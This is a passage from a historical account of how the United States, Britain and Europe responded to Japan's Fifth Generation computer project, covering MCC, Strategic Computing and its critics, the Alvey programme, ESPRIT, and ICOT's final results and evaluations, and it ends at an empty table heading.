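Roland concludes that the programme never achieved machine intelligence, mainly because its managers failed to make the separate parts work together. He still thinks DARPA probably spent the money as well as any government research programme would have. He also criticises Congress for never asking what had happened to the original goal.

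He also considers whether Strategic Computing succeeded as a response to Japan. The American lead in AI and software grew during the decade, so the program's supporters could say that the warning had worked, but chip makers, software companies and the film industry's graphics specialists also deserve some of the credit. And if DARPA's visitors were right, Japan had already chosen the wrong approach before the Americans responded.

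### MCC

William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Orlando, Florida, early in 1982, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. The meeting led to MCC, a consortium that the companies formed over the following year. They chose Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, to run it from Austin, Texas. Clifford, in *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, quotes Norris as saying that the need to cooperate "stems principally from the Japanese threat". Norris also proposed, unsuccessfully, banning Japanese graduate students from American universities.

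MCC had 21 members by 1985 and a research budget of nearly $70 million. That was about six times what the Fifth Generation project had received in an average year of its first stage, though MCC's work was broader. It had four research programmes:

- A ten-year programme on advanced computers and AI, which was the closest to the Japanese project.
- An eight-year programme on using computers to design chips.
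- A seven-year programme on better tools for writing software.
- A six-year programme on packaging chips and assembling them automatically.

Joining MCC cost $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and members also paid for the programmes that interested them. For three years, only the companies that had paid for a programme could use its patents. This gave MCC a good reason to keep quiet about its work, so the consortium formed to answer Japan was more closed than ICOT. MCC made some exceptions. The *Report on the microelectronics and computer technology corporation conference* describes a meeting where MCC invited non-members to discuss software design and announced its own software project, LEONARDO.

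MCC's members may have had American rivals in mind as well as Japanese ones. IBM sold nearly $29 billion of electronics a year, while the first 13 members together sold about $32 billion. Clifford quotes an aide to Senator Gary Hart who thought that IBM's move into new markets and the deregulation of telecommunications had helped to make companies interested. Neither IBM nor AT&T joined. A medium-sized computer maker had good reason to share research costs whether its strongest competitor was Japanese or American.

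The warning about Japan had a clearer effect on the law. American antitrust law, which forbids companies from restricting competition, made joint research risky because a company that lost a case could owe three times the damage. The Justice Department had informally allowed MCC to go ahead, but its members wanted more certainty. An aide to Senator John Glenn, who sponsored one of the bills, called joint research "a matter of survival" and pointed out that Japan allowed it. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee was sceptical, but in 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which limited the penalty for registered research ventures to the actual damage.

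By 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered under the Act. Some would surely have formed without it, as MCC did before the law existed. But the Act made it easier for any group of companies to share research, whether or not the Fifth Generation project succeeded.

Yoshi Tsurumi, a professor of international business in New York, supported joint research but doubted that the law was the main problem. He blamed short-sighted American managers and told Clifford that the critical question was whether MCC's members could turn its research into products. He said Japanese companies shared basic research and then competed fiercely to sell the results.

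MCC spent about $300 million in its first eight years, during which many members left and others joined. Its best-known AI project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge in a form that computers could reason with. McCarthy had found this kind of work missing at ICOT. Lenat's team continued it in a separate company in the 1990s, but Cyc never became the general reasoning machine that researchers in both countries had hoped for.

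In 1983 a congressional aide told DARPA that it was not doing enough about Japan. In 1990 the Bush administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, for using the agency's money to support an American company that was talking to Japanese investors. Fields was trying to help American industry compete, but the White House objected to the government choosing which businesses to support. MCC hired him soon afterward, and it closed in 2000.

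### The dispute over automated weapons

The main critics of Strategic Computing's military aims were computer scientists. In October 1981 some of them at a Xerox research centre in California began an electronic discussion about computers and nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which they formally set up in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced his missile defence plan.

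CPSR's members asked who would program a robot vehicle's rules for opening fire, and how it would recognise friendly soldiers or children in its path. The vehicle was officially a scout, but they expected the Army to turn it into a tank. They most feared computers controlling nuclear weapons. Severo Ornstein and Terry Winograd, two of the group's leading members, argued that such programs were unreliable and unpredictable. Critics of missile defence warned that a bug in one could start a war.

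DARPA's published plan gave good reason to worry. It discussed autonomous vehicles that might carry out attacks, and said defence against nuclear missiles would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems because people could not react quickly enough. It also acknowledged that commanders worried about how autonomous machines would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force can change quickly.

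DARPA argued that computers were already making mistakes in battle because they were too rigid. Its plan describes a radar meant to track enemy aircraft in a then-recent war. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent planes in groups of four that suddenly flew apart. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to fix a problem that a person could have understood at once. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt by themselves.

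DARPA and its critics agreed that an enemy would do things programmers had not foreseen. DARPA therefore wanted to build machines with better judgement. The critics answered that nobody could test a machine's judgement against situations nobody had thought of, so people should continue to decide whether to kill. The radar example shows that rigid software can fail badly, but not that more adaptable software would fail less often or less dangerously. Two defence experts, William Perry and Duane Adams, disputed the critics' claim that nobody could write sufficiently reliable software for missile defence.

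At a Senate hearing on missile defence in April 1984, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked Cooper whether a president would have time to decide before an automated system fired at what appeared to be Soviet missiles. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a carnival. Biden replied that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". As with Japan, Cooper was making a case to Congress that he did not believe. He doubted that missile defence would work in his lifetime and was glad to move the research out of DARPA.

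Roland found no evidence for many critics' suspicion that Strategic Computing was a front for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme. The two were easy to confuse because they had similar names, Congress heard about them within weeks of each other, and DARPA was involved in both. The confusion may have hurt CPSR's case against Strategic Computing by tying it to a much bigger argument about nuclear strategy.

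The argument about Japan probably helped Strategic Computing through Congress before its critics were ready. That timing mattered more than any effort to use Japan to silence the safety objections, and there is little sign of such an effort. Congress approved the programme in December 1983, four months before the Senate hearing. Ornstein and two colleagues published their assessment of it in a leading computing journal in February 1985, after DARPA had signed most of its early contracts. The argument about Japan also encouraged people like Battista to ask whether DARPA was spending enough rather than what it was building.

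CPSR also had little support from the people whose cooperation DARPA needed. Most computer scientists welcomed the new money and worried mainly that it would all go to a few favoured universities. In the Pentagon, CPSR's opposition improved the programme's reputation, because the machines it warned about appealed to officers. DARPA never built the autonomous weapons that the critics feared, mostly because its computer vision and reasoning systems were not good enough to control them.

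## The British and European response: Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference of October 1981 hoping to do business. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, thought joint ventures with Japanese companies were the best way to save the British industry. Japanese officials had little interest in British companies but were keen to bring British academics into the Fifth Generation project. Drawing on interviews with civil servants, Ringrose reports in *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (1994) that the delegates came home "deeply shaken" and afraid of a brain drain. They told Baker that Britain needed a large programme of its own. Eighteen months later the government approved one, the Alvey Programme.

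### What the delegates knew

*Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) reports that the delegates who visited Tokyo told colleagues the Japanese were very serious about creating a new kind of computing. Work on a fifth-generation computer had not yet begun, so there was none to show them. They judged Japan's intentions fairly, but their account gave little indication of what Japanese engineers could do. DARPA's visitors saw the same project and thought it had chosen the wrong technical path.

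The British had better reason to worry about Japan than the Americans did, because Japan was ahead of Britain in sales of information technology but behind the United States. In 1981 Japan had 19% of the world market, Britain had 4% and the United States had 47%.

Britain was doing well, however, in the Japanese project's own subject. In January 1984 the physicist Lord Flowers told the House of Lords that Alvey was "a direct response" to the Japanese plans. According to Hansard (1984), the official record, he also said that Britain was ahead of Japan "for the time being" in declarative languages, the family that includes Prolog, and complained that the British programme had largely left them out. Flowers had a stake in this claim because he ran Imperial College, where Robert Kowalski worked, but the claim had some basis, since Kowalski had helped to invent the method that Japan was adopting.

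### How a budget fight became a national programme

The campaign for a British programme had started before the delegates left for Tokyo. In September 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council, which paid for university research, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by 25% over five years. Its advisers thought microelectronics had already benefited from an earlier expansion, which a Japanese chip programme had helped prompt. Laurence Clarke, an engineer at the electronics company GEC who chaired one of the council's committees, wanted to stop the cut. He and David Thomas, who worked for the council, decided the best way was to propose a national programme so large that it would need far more money. They modelled it on ESPRIT, a European scheme then in preparation. Kowalski and Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, had separately asked the council for a special AI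 programme that August.

Clarke's committee made little progress until the delegates returned with their news. All six then joined the committee's members and various officials for a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford, in January 1982. The group proposed spending £250 million over five years, with AI as the single focus.

Later that month the delegates and the workshop's organisers presented the plan to company directors at a London hotel. The directors agreed that Britain needed a programme, but objected that officials and academics had designed this one without them. Baker therefore appointed a committee under John Alvey, the head of technology at British Telecom. It had six members from industry, several civil servants and one academic, whom Baker's department added after the first meeting.

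### Four technologies and a new name for AI

The Alvey committee's September 1982 report recommended research on very large chips, methods for writing reliable software, the "man-machine interface" (which covered speech recognition and better displays), and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS).

IKBS was AI under another name. In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, published a very negative review of AI for the research council that put the real benefits at least 25 years away. Georghiou, who helped to write the official evaluation of Alvey, says the review badly damaged the field, and that by 1981 a group of leading academics wanted to revive it without using the tainted name. He says the replacement was obviously designed by a committee.

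Lighthill had divided AI into three parts. Ostler (1990) argues in *The Alvey Programme* that this theoretical scheme had an exaggerated effect once administrators began to use it, and that support for the whole field suffered. Several prominent British researchers left for American laboratories. The accuracy of Lighthill's forecast is hard to judge from British experience because his review helped to slow British research. American researchers, who did not have this handicap, were selling expert systems by the early 1980s. Those products were narrow, though, so one could reasonably say that Lighthill was right if his forecast was about machines with broad abilities.

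The change of name did not win AI much money. The table compares the Abingdon plan with the Alvey committee's.

| Area | Abingdon, January 1982 | Alvey, September 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | £65m | £90m |
| Computer-aided chip design | £45m | £25m |
| Software engineering | £30m | £70m |
| Man-machine interface | £5m | £44m |
| IKBS research | £30m | £26m |
| Demonstration projects | £30m | £58m |
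| Other | £45m | £39m |
| Total | £250m | £352m |

The total rose by £102 million, while the sum for AI research fell to about 7% of the total. Some of the demonstration projects would also use AI, so its real share was somewhat larger. Even so, a programme that began as an answer to Japanese reasoning machines was now mainly about chips and software. GEC and Plessey, another electronics company, both had men on the committee, and both made chips, many for the armed forces. The industrialist who drafted the chip section told Keliher that he had seen no point in starting again and had reused a paper already written for ESPRIT.

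### The decision and the debate

Margaret Thatcher's government had promised to stop interfering in industry, and some officials disliked the plan. Keliher found no cost-benefit analysis in the committee's report. A Treasury official described to him a "Red Jelly Test", in which the Treasury replaced the name of a technology in a funding request with the words "red jelly". If the argument read just as well, it was not specific to that technology.

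Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, took the plan to Thatcher and, by his own account, endured an hour-long tirade. She approved it only after Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, assured her that industry would pay its share. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of industrial projects whose results would be widely shared, but Thatcher refused to go above 50%.

The government announced its decision on 28 April 1983. The programme would cost £350 million over five years, of which the state would pay about £200 million. Public money would cover all of the £50 million spent by universities and half of the £300 million spent by companies. When a junior minister, Lord Trefgarne, repeated the statement in the House of Lords, Lord Avebury, a Liberal, asked how much Japan was now spending on the fifth-generation computer. Trefgarne said he had "no reliable figures" beyond those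 in the Alvey report, but was sure that the sum was "fairly substantial" (Hansard, 1983).

None of the peers who spoke asked whether Japan was actually ahead. Labour and Liberal speakers complained that the government had taken eight months to reply to the report and had cut its own contribution by £34 million. As in Congress that spring, the opposition argued that the government was not doing enough about Japan. The delegation had gone to Tokyo to look for partners, but the main result was a programme to compete with Japan. Avebury asked about working with Japan on particular projects, an idea from the Alvey report, and Trefgarne answered that the government had not ruled it out but had no such plans.

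The following January, the Earl of Bessborough did give the Lords a figure for Japan's spending, quoting an estimate of $500 million. That was close to what Japan had announced for the whole decade, but the Fifth Generation project was receiving about $11 million a year. The British government planned to spend £40 million a year (roughly $60 million) on Alvey. Alvey covered much more ground than the Japanese project, so a fairer comparison is with its AI research alone, which was to get about $8 million a year from the state and industry together. On AI, then, the two countries planned to spend similar amounts. With a reliable figure, the peers would have seen that Britain could easily afford an effort the size of Japan's.

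Most of the public money was not new either. According to the statement, three departments would find their shares within their existing budgets for the period covered by the government's spending plans. The Ministry of Defence had been considering its own chip programme, which it would have paid for in full, but by joining Alvey it could get similar research for half the price. The warning about Japan therefore changed who worked together, and on what, much more than it changed government spending.

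### What Alvey achieved

Brian Oakley, a civil servant who had run the research council, became Alvey's director. His office eventually committed £150 million to 198 projects involving 115 companies. The government also commissioned researchers at the universities of Sussex and Manchester to follow the programme as it happened, which they did from 1983 to 1990. *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991) is their final report.

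According to Georghiou's summary of the evaluation, Alvey largely met its technical aims. It built up a large research community and gave British industry some competence in AI that it had lacked. But the companies that were supposed to benefit kept losing ground. GEC, Plessey and others went through mergers and takeovers that did little to stop their decline. Academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners, and few firms were willing or able to turn the research into products. Two of the bodies that funded Alvey also funded the evaluation, which makes its gloomy conclusion easier to trust.

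Oakley came to much the same view in *Look Back in Alvey*. He credits the programme with better cooperation between universities and companies and with a pool of skilled people, but concedes that it had led to few commercially successful products. He blames this on conditions outside the programme, especially high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing.

The programme caused some of its own trouble. Oakley's office bought researchers a large number of new and untried GEC computers, and according to Ostler the only reason was patriotism. The AI researchers suffered more from this than the software engineers did. Oakley called the purchase an expensive mistake, though Ostler complains that nobody worked out how expensive. Georghiou describes a project delayed by a rule about using British hardware. Someone on it compared the British machine to a Trabant, the notoriously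 poor East German car, and its American rival to a Ferrari. Researchers were left with worse tools than their foreign competitors, which worked against any aim of catching up.

Britain also had too few trained people. Flowers told the Lords that many of the best graduates in software and electronics had gone abroad, and that Britain needed to educate and employ at least twice as many over the next five years. The Alvey committee had recommended 780 more graduates in the subject. When Avebury asked in April 1983 whether the government would provide them, Trefgarne said he would take advice and write to him. The government paid for some new lecturers and student places, but the evaluation still found that projects had trouble hiring and keeping staff.

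Flowers had also warned that defence officials dominated the chip research and might misjudge what ordinary customers wanted. Plessey was investing £50 million in a type of chip for military radar, while Japan was putting about four times as much into a related type for the commercial market. Keliher concluded, while the programme was still running, that it favoured the short-term interests of large defence and telecommunications companies. If he and Flowers were right, more research money alone would not have saved the industry, because the companies were aiming at the wrong customers.

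### The end of the programme

An industry committee proposed a successor to Alvey that would pay for applications as well as research. The committee sought $1.5 billion, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. In 1988 the government declined to continue on anything like that scale. The research programme that followed had less than £60 million of public money over three years, under half of Alvey's annual rate.

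Timothy Walker, who ran the new programme, justified the decision by arguing that if Alvey had taught companies and universities to work together, they no longer needed to be paid to do it, and if it had not, a second attempt would fail too. Ostler thought this ignored what sudden changes in funding do to research. When a five-year programme ends, people who have built their careers around it learn that the next one may not last. Walker's argument also assumes that cooperation was Alvey's only purpose, but the original case for Alvey was that Britain needed the technology.

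Alarm over the Fifth Generation project had been strong enough to start a British programme, but it had faded by the time ministers decided not to renew it. The Japanese project still had several years to run, and if fear of it had been the main reason for British policy, ministers would probably have waited for the outcome.

Georghiou has since pointed to some long-term benefits of Alvey, but his examples prove little. Alvey supported object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that Microsoft was using a quarter of a century later, but researchers in other countries were developing it too. Alvey also backed a project on mobile information systems at Racal, a military radio company. Georghiou calls the project an important step towards Vodafone, the mobile telephone service that Racal launched in 1985. But the government announced the project only in November 1983, which left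 little time for its results to shape a national network.

### ESPRIT

ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, grew out of a small forecasting group that the European Commission set up in 1978. The group concluded that Europe's growth depended on new industries such as computing. Etienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, then brought together the heads of Europe's twelve largest information technology companies, among them Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and the British firms GEC, Plessey and ICL. He wanted them to manufacture together, but they refused to give up their separate strengths. They settled on pre-competitive research, which was far enough from the market for the companies to share safely. It also complied with European competition law and international trade rules, which both restricted subsidies for products.

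Keliher dates the idea for ESPRIT to 1979 and says it was in no way a response to the Fifth Generation project. The dates support this, since Davignon was meeting the companies at least a year before the Tokyo conference. But ESPRIT was partly a response to Japan in general, because Davignon was worried about Europe's falling market share and a technology gap with both Japan and the United States. The Commission sent its proposal to national governments only in May 1982, when the Fifth Generation project was famous, and the publicity may have made it easier to persuade them.

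That December, the governments approved a pilot phase costing 11.5 million European currency units, or about £6.5 million. About 70% of the money went to the twelve companies whose staff had helped to design the scheme. The main programme began in 1984, and ESPRIT spent 4.7 billion units over ten years. Every project had to include at least two independent companies from at least two member countries, according to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*. A company therefore had to find a foreign partner before it could collect a subsidy, even for work it was already doing at home.

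ESPRIT and Alvey overlapped heavily. Derek Roberts of GEC, who worked on the chip plans for both, told Ringrose that they were "identical programmes". Philip Hughes, the chairman of the software company Logica, took Alvey's software plans to Brussels while colleagues in London were still writing them. Yet the British officials on the Alvey committee kept the Commission out of their discussions, which Oakley later called childish. Ringrose argues that they saw ESPRIT as a threat to their own budgets. She was testing a theory about competition between officials, so she was looking for this sort of motive, but Oakley and several colleagues confirmed the rivalry in interviews.

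Reviewers disagreed about ESPRIT's results, partly because they were judging different things. By April 1986 an independent board had reported that the programme was progressing faster than expected and had started cooperation across Europe at all levels. The Council of the European Communities (1988) cited this finding when it approved the next phase. The European Court of Auditors later looked at sales and, according to Tech Monitor, concluded that ESPRIT had failed to make European electronics competitive. Europe accounted for 34% of the world market for integrated circuits but supplied only 9%. The auditors complained that many projects had paid little attention to whether anyone would buy the results.

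ESPRIT's lasting effect was on how research was organised. Georghiou, writing in 2018, traces the project structures of the European Union's later research programmes, including the one then running, to ESPRIT.

### Several governments, one warning

Observers from fourteen other countries joined the British team at the Tokyo conference, so many governments heard the same news at the same time. Their responses roughly test how much the warning caused. Keliher's survey of national programmes shows how much several of these governments were already doing.

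| Government | Before the Tokyo conference | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A military chip programme from 1978; DARPA rebuilding its computing budget | Strategic Computing; a law that made joint research easier |
| Britain | A planned 25% cut in the research council's microelectronics spending | Alvey, with about £200m of public money |
| European Community | ESPRIT in preparation from 1979 or 1980 | ESPRIT pilot in 1983, main programme in 1984 |
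| France | A chip plan from 1977; a £225m programme in computing and electronics from 1979 | A national research programme, plus ESPRIT |
| West Germany | About £1 billion spent on computing plans between 1967 and 1979 | A national research programme, plus ESPRIT |

France and West Germany had been subsidising their computer industries for more than a decade, mostly because of IBM. The Fifth Generation project came too late to have caused these policies, though it may have added to them. The warning probably made the most difference in Britain, where the research council was about to make cuts and the government disliked industrial subsidies on principle. Clarke's committee had failed to get more money by ordinary means but succeeded once it could present its request as an answer to Japan.

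Even in Britain, the warning was not enough on its own. Reay Atkinson, the civil servant who led the delegation to Tokyo, told Ringrose that "Alvey was an accident". He attributed it to an ambitious junior minister, a group of persuasive officials and a prime minister who wanted something constructive to show before the Falklands War restored her popularity. If any of these had been missing, the delegates' report might have had no more effect than the many other warnings that ministers received about British industries.

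The governments were not acting independently, so the comparison is weaker than their number suggests. Clarke and Thomas copied the idea of a large collaborative programme from ESPRIT, British companies helped design both schemes, and each government could cite the others' spending as another reason for its own. The Alvey report cited new programmes in the United States and Europe, as well as Japan's, as a serious challenge to Britain.

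The content of the programmes suggests that the warning did not determine what they funded. Japan had based its project on logic programming, but none of Alvey, ESPRIT or Strategic Computing made it central to their plans. The Pentagon asked for military machines, and the British and European companies asked for help with chips and software. Most of them had wanted these things before Japan began talking about a fifth generation of computers.

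## What the Fifth Generation delivered, and who had been right

While Western governments spent most of their money on chips, software and military machines, ICOT kept to its plan to build a parallel computer for logic programming. In June 1992 it invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to judge the results. Its engineers had reached the speed target that the planners set in 1981, but they had not built a computer that could hold a conversation, and Japan's computer makers did not want to sell the parallel machine.

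### The machines and their language

ICOT started with Prolog and the PSI, a single-user computer for running it. The first PSI's processor filled more than ten circuit boards and the second's filled three, according to Furukawa's summary, which Kahaner passed on. By the end of the project, a processor fitted on one board.

Prolog turned out to be a poor fit for parallel machines. It could not describe several processes that run at once and exchange data, which is most of what an operating system for a parallel computer has to do. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda, one of the project's researchers, designed a language that could. It became the core of KL1, which ICOT used for nearly all its later software.

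When several rules could apply, Prolog tries one, and if that fails it goes back and tries the next. KL1 picks one rule that passes an opening test and never goes back, so the processors don't have to keep track of alternatives. But going back let the bicycle program find every part of a bicycle without any instructions for the search. KL1 programmers had to write the search themselves. Chikayama (1994), in *Parallel Basic Software*, concedes that this made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the project's researchers hoped to recover Prolog's search eventually, but KL1's basic design never changed.

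Clark (1992), who had helped invent this family of languages, defended the choice in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. He argued that when ICOT had to decide, no other kind of logic programming could both run efficiently on many processors and express an operating system. He may well have been right, but ICOT had still given up part of what had made logic programming attractive.

ICOT first connected PSI processors into a prototype called Multi-PSI, then built five models of the final machine, the parallel inference machine (PIM). Its engineers wrote the operating system, PIMOS, entirely in KL1. *What is PIM?*, a sheet from ICOT's 1992 demonstrations, reports that each processor in the two main models ran at 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second on a short program that joins two lists. A full-size system of one model had 512 processors and ran at about 250 million steps a second.

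The plan had asked for at least 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS) from about 1,000 processors, so ICOT passed the minimum with half the processors. The result is slightly weaker than it looks. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, says a PIM reached about 100 million LIPS but adds that these "may not quite be the original LIPS", probably because a step in KL1 does less than a step in Prolog. Joining lists is also a very easy test.

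A harder test came from mathematics, where ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, solved some open problems about quasigroups, a type of algebraic structure. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, says one of them took 3 hours on a 256-processor PIM and would have taken a month on a single processor. Since 256 times 3 hours is 32 days, the processors lost almost no time communicating with one another. This was impressive because nobody could predict how the search would branch, so the system had to share out the work as it went along.

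ICOT also had about 20 parallel applications, including programs for designing chips, comparing proteins and predicting possible judgements in a criminal case. But the project did not fulfil its planners' broader promises. *A Constraint and Object Oriented Fifth Generation Programming Language and its Compiler* (2022) calls it a general failure because its aims were too ambitious, and lists machine translation and pattern recognition among the features it did not achieve.

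The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The yen's rise brought the dollar total close to the $450 million of seed money that the government had announced. At the exchange rate of the early 1980s, the yen total was worth about $220 million, roughly half of what foreigners had heard. The project had grown from forty engineers in one room to 90 by the tenth year, with another 500 people working under contract at the companies.

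### Why the machines found no market

Special hardware was a reasonable idea in 1982, when the planned PSI was meant to let a single researcher run Prolog at the speed of a large American computer.

Ordinary processors became about 100 times more powerful between 1982 and 1992, by Bell's estimate. ICOT's processors improved at about the same pace. Furukawa says their speed on sequential work quadrupled every three years, or about 100-fold in ten. But ordinary workstations also gained from better compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, which had become much better at handling Prolog. By June 1992, as Clark told ICOT, a $5,000 workstation could run Prolog about as fast as a PSI, and it came with the Unix tools that many people depended on. He also reminded ICOT that special machines for Lisp, the main American AI language, had already failed for the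 same reason.

Stickel explained why this kept happening. A special processor can beat a general one built with the same effort, but its maker has to recover the development cost from far fewer customers. The maker of a mass-market processor earns enough to keep improving it, until it catches up even at tasks that don't suit it well. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, added in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that Japanese companies had no experience designing microprocessors when the project began. One could therefore accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog RISC chips, a new kind of processor that used simple, fast instructions and was still improving in performance every year.

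A customer who bought a PIM anyway would have found it hard to use. In Chikayama's account, KL1 was the machine's only high-level language, so existing programs in other languages were useless there. The operating system looked unfamiliar. The engineers also had not thought much about the cost of the hardware's many experimental features.

After the main project ended, ICOT in effect tested its decision to build special hardware. It wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into C, a language that almost any computer can run. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that KLIC reached 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from the American company DEC. If these figures are comparable with those for PIM, one ordinary workstation in 1993 was between 3 and 12 times as fast as a PIM processor. By the same figures, about a hundred workstations would have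 matched the 512-processor machine, although a network of them would have lost far more time to communication.

ICOT's engineers then ran the single-processor version of KLIC on the PIM itself. On average, it was about as fast as the older version written to use the machine's special features, which Chikayama calls unexpected. The comparison slightly favors KLIC, because the older version was also prepared for parallel work and KLIC was not. Still, the result suggests that the special circuits, which made the machine unsaleable, did not add much speed.

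MITI's own assessment committee concluded that the results deserved high marks academically but were too far from the market's needs for companies to commercialise within a few years. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) says that MITI's strategy "backfired" because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. The same companies had lent ICOT its engineers, some of them reluctantly.

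### Giving the software away

In August 1992 ICOT put 77 programs on the internet for anyone to copy. By late 1994 people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files, and only 40% of the transfers went to Japan. But most of the large programs would not run without a PIM. KLIC partly removed this obstacle, though ICOT's *NOTICES FOR IFS KL1 PROGRAM EXECUTION ON KLIC* warned that the large programs relied heavily on PIMOS and would be fairly difficult to move.

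The New York Times treated the giveaway as a sign of defeat in a story of 5 June 1992, headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation" (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). It said the project was "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and failing to produce technology that Japan's industry wanted, and that the government was now willing to give the software to anyone, "even foreigners". That last point is unfair, since the planners had promised in 1981 to share their results, but the story was right about the commercial failure. The newspaper also observed that Japan's famous patience had become a liability, because ICOT had stayed on a course that seemed wise in 1982 while the computer industry moved in another direction.

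### What the invited judges thought

ICOT held its evaluation workshop on 3 June, two days before that story. Its *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) says that ICOT expected leading foreign scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, so the judges were friendly. Clark admitted to a "vested interest". Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, more frankly compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials in the room. The speakers, whom he called the "Logic Programming Mafia", stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for ICOT to continue.

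Their written reports are therefore most useful where they disagree with one another or admit a weakness. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project "an outstanding success" as science. He wrote that by an economist's test it was "a total failure", with an economic impact probably close to zero. He rejected that test because basic research needs many years to pay off, and he thought the eventual impact would probably be enormous.

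Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, called the project a considerable success and stressed that it had met its main concrete target, which was for speed. He thought the original announcement had raised expectations that the project could never have satisfied. Bibel similarly complained that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. The mistake was easy to make, given what JIPDEC's own report had promised. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, told The New York Times that critics had once called the project "too reckless" and now complained that it had failed to achieve its grand goals.

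Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technological goals, but he and others had hoped for proof that logic programming was better than the alternatives. ICOT's applications showed only that logic programming was practical. He blamed this partly on ICOT's artificial development process, in which the people writing the programs were not the people who needed them.

The more detached visitors were less impressed. Michard, who came from a French research institute and did not work in the field, admired the machine but thought that people elsewhere had built similar applications on ordinary computers (*Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, 1992). Gallaire, who had run a European laboratory with much in common with ICOT, had never believed in the grand plan. But he had expected someone to be using some of the technology by 1992, and he was disappointed that the Japanese manufacturers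 were not (*Report on FGCS Project*).

Nobody at the workshop seriously disputed the engineering or could point to a product. The participants differed mostly over the project's scientific influence, which is harder to measure. Clark claimed that it had had more impact than any other project in computer science. But much of that impact came from the alarm and spending the project prompted abroad, and the Western programmes mostly did not adopt logic programming. The enormous long-run effect that Bibel predicted has not arrived. *A Constraint and Object Oriented Fifth Generation Programming Language and its Compiler* says that neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write, have since succeeded in translation and pattern recognition, leaving fewer uses for logic programming.

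The evidence for an effect on people is better. Tick, who worked at ICOT for a year, saw engineers from rival companies collaborate, publish in international journals and, in several cases, leave their employers, which was unusual in a country of lifetime employment. Uchida counted about 30 researchers who moved from the project to major universities between 1991 and 1993. Some of this would have happened anyway, and Tick thought ICOT had coincided with larger changes in Japan.

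### Feigenbaum goes back to Japan

In March 1992 Edward Feigenbaum led an American panel, funded by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, to Japan to study expert systems. The panel's report, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* by Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues (1994), first came out in May 1993. It drew on visits to 19 sites, and the Japanese hosts could review a draft. Feigenbaum was returning to the subject of his own warning, now with evidence from working systems.

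The United States still led in both the quality and quantity of basic research, according to the findings summarised in Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*. In applied research, the two countries did about the same amount of work, but Japan's was better. Japan had caught up in applications, and its number of systems was growing faster. It also led in combining expert systems with other software and in putting them into consumer products.

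The panel measured applications relative to the size of each country's economy. The American economy was much larger, so the United States still had more systems in total.

One of Feigenbaum's examples was Sekisui Heim, a maker of prefabricated houses that heard about expert systems in 1984. It bought most of a small AI company, invested about $3.5 million, and by its own estimate was saving about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum attributed the Japanese success to companies' willingness to try the technology "without endless analysis and discussion", and to the support that customers got from big computer makers such as Hitachi and Fujitsu. Neither explanation involves ICOT's machines. Michael Dertouzos at MIT came closest to predicting this outcome, because he had feared that Japan would be quicker at turning American research into products.

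Feigenbaum had a motive to report that America's position was "good but getting worse", because he had spent a decade asking for more support for his field. But the panel's finding on basic research contradicted his old warning, which makes the whole report more believable.

Its larger weakness was that it compared the two countries by counting expert systems. This seemed sensible in the early 1990s, when thousands of them were in routine use around the world. Americans and Japanese had spent ten years worrying about who was ahead in expert systems, but neural networks later replaced them at the center of AI. After that, a country's lead in expert systems was a poor guide to its position in the field.

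Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argued that the planners of 1981 had no alternative to logic because neural networks were then "a good seven years away". He also thought the plans for Japan's next national programme, Real World Computing, were almost identical to the Fifth Generation plan, with neural networks in place of logic.

### Scoring the forecasts of 1983

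The table compares three sets of forecasts with the situation around 1993. McCarthy's come from his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), and DARPA's are the private opinions of the officials who had visited Japan.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
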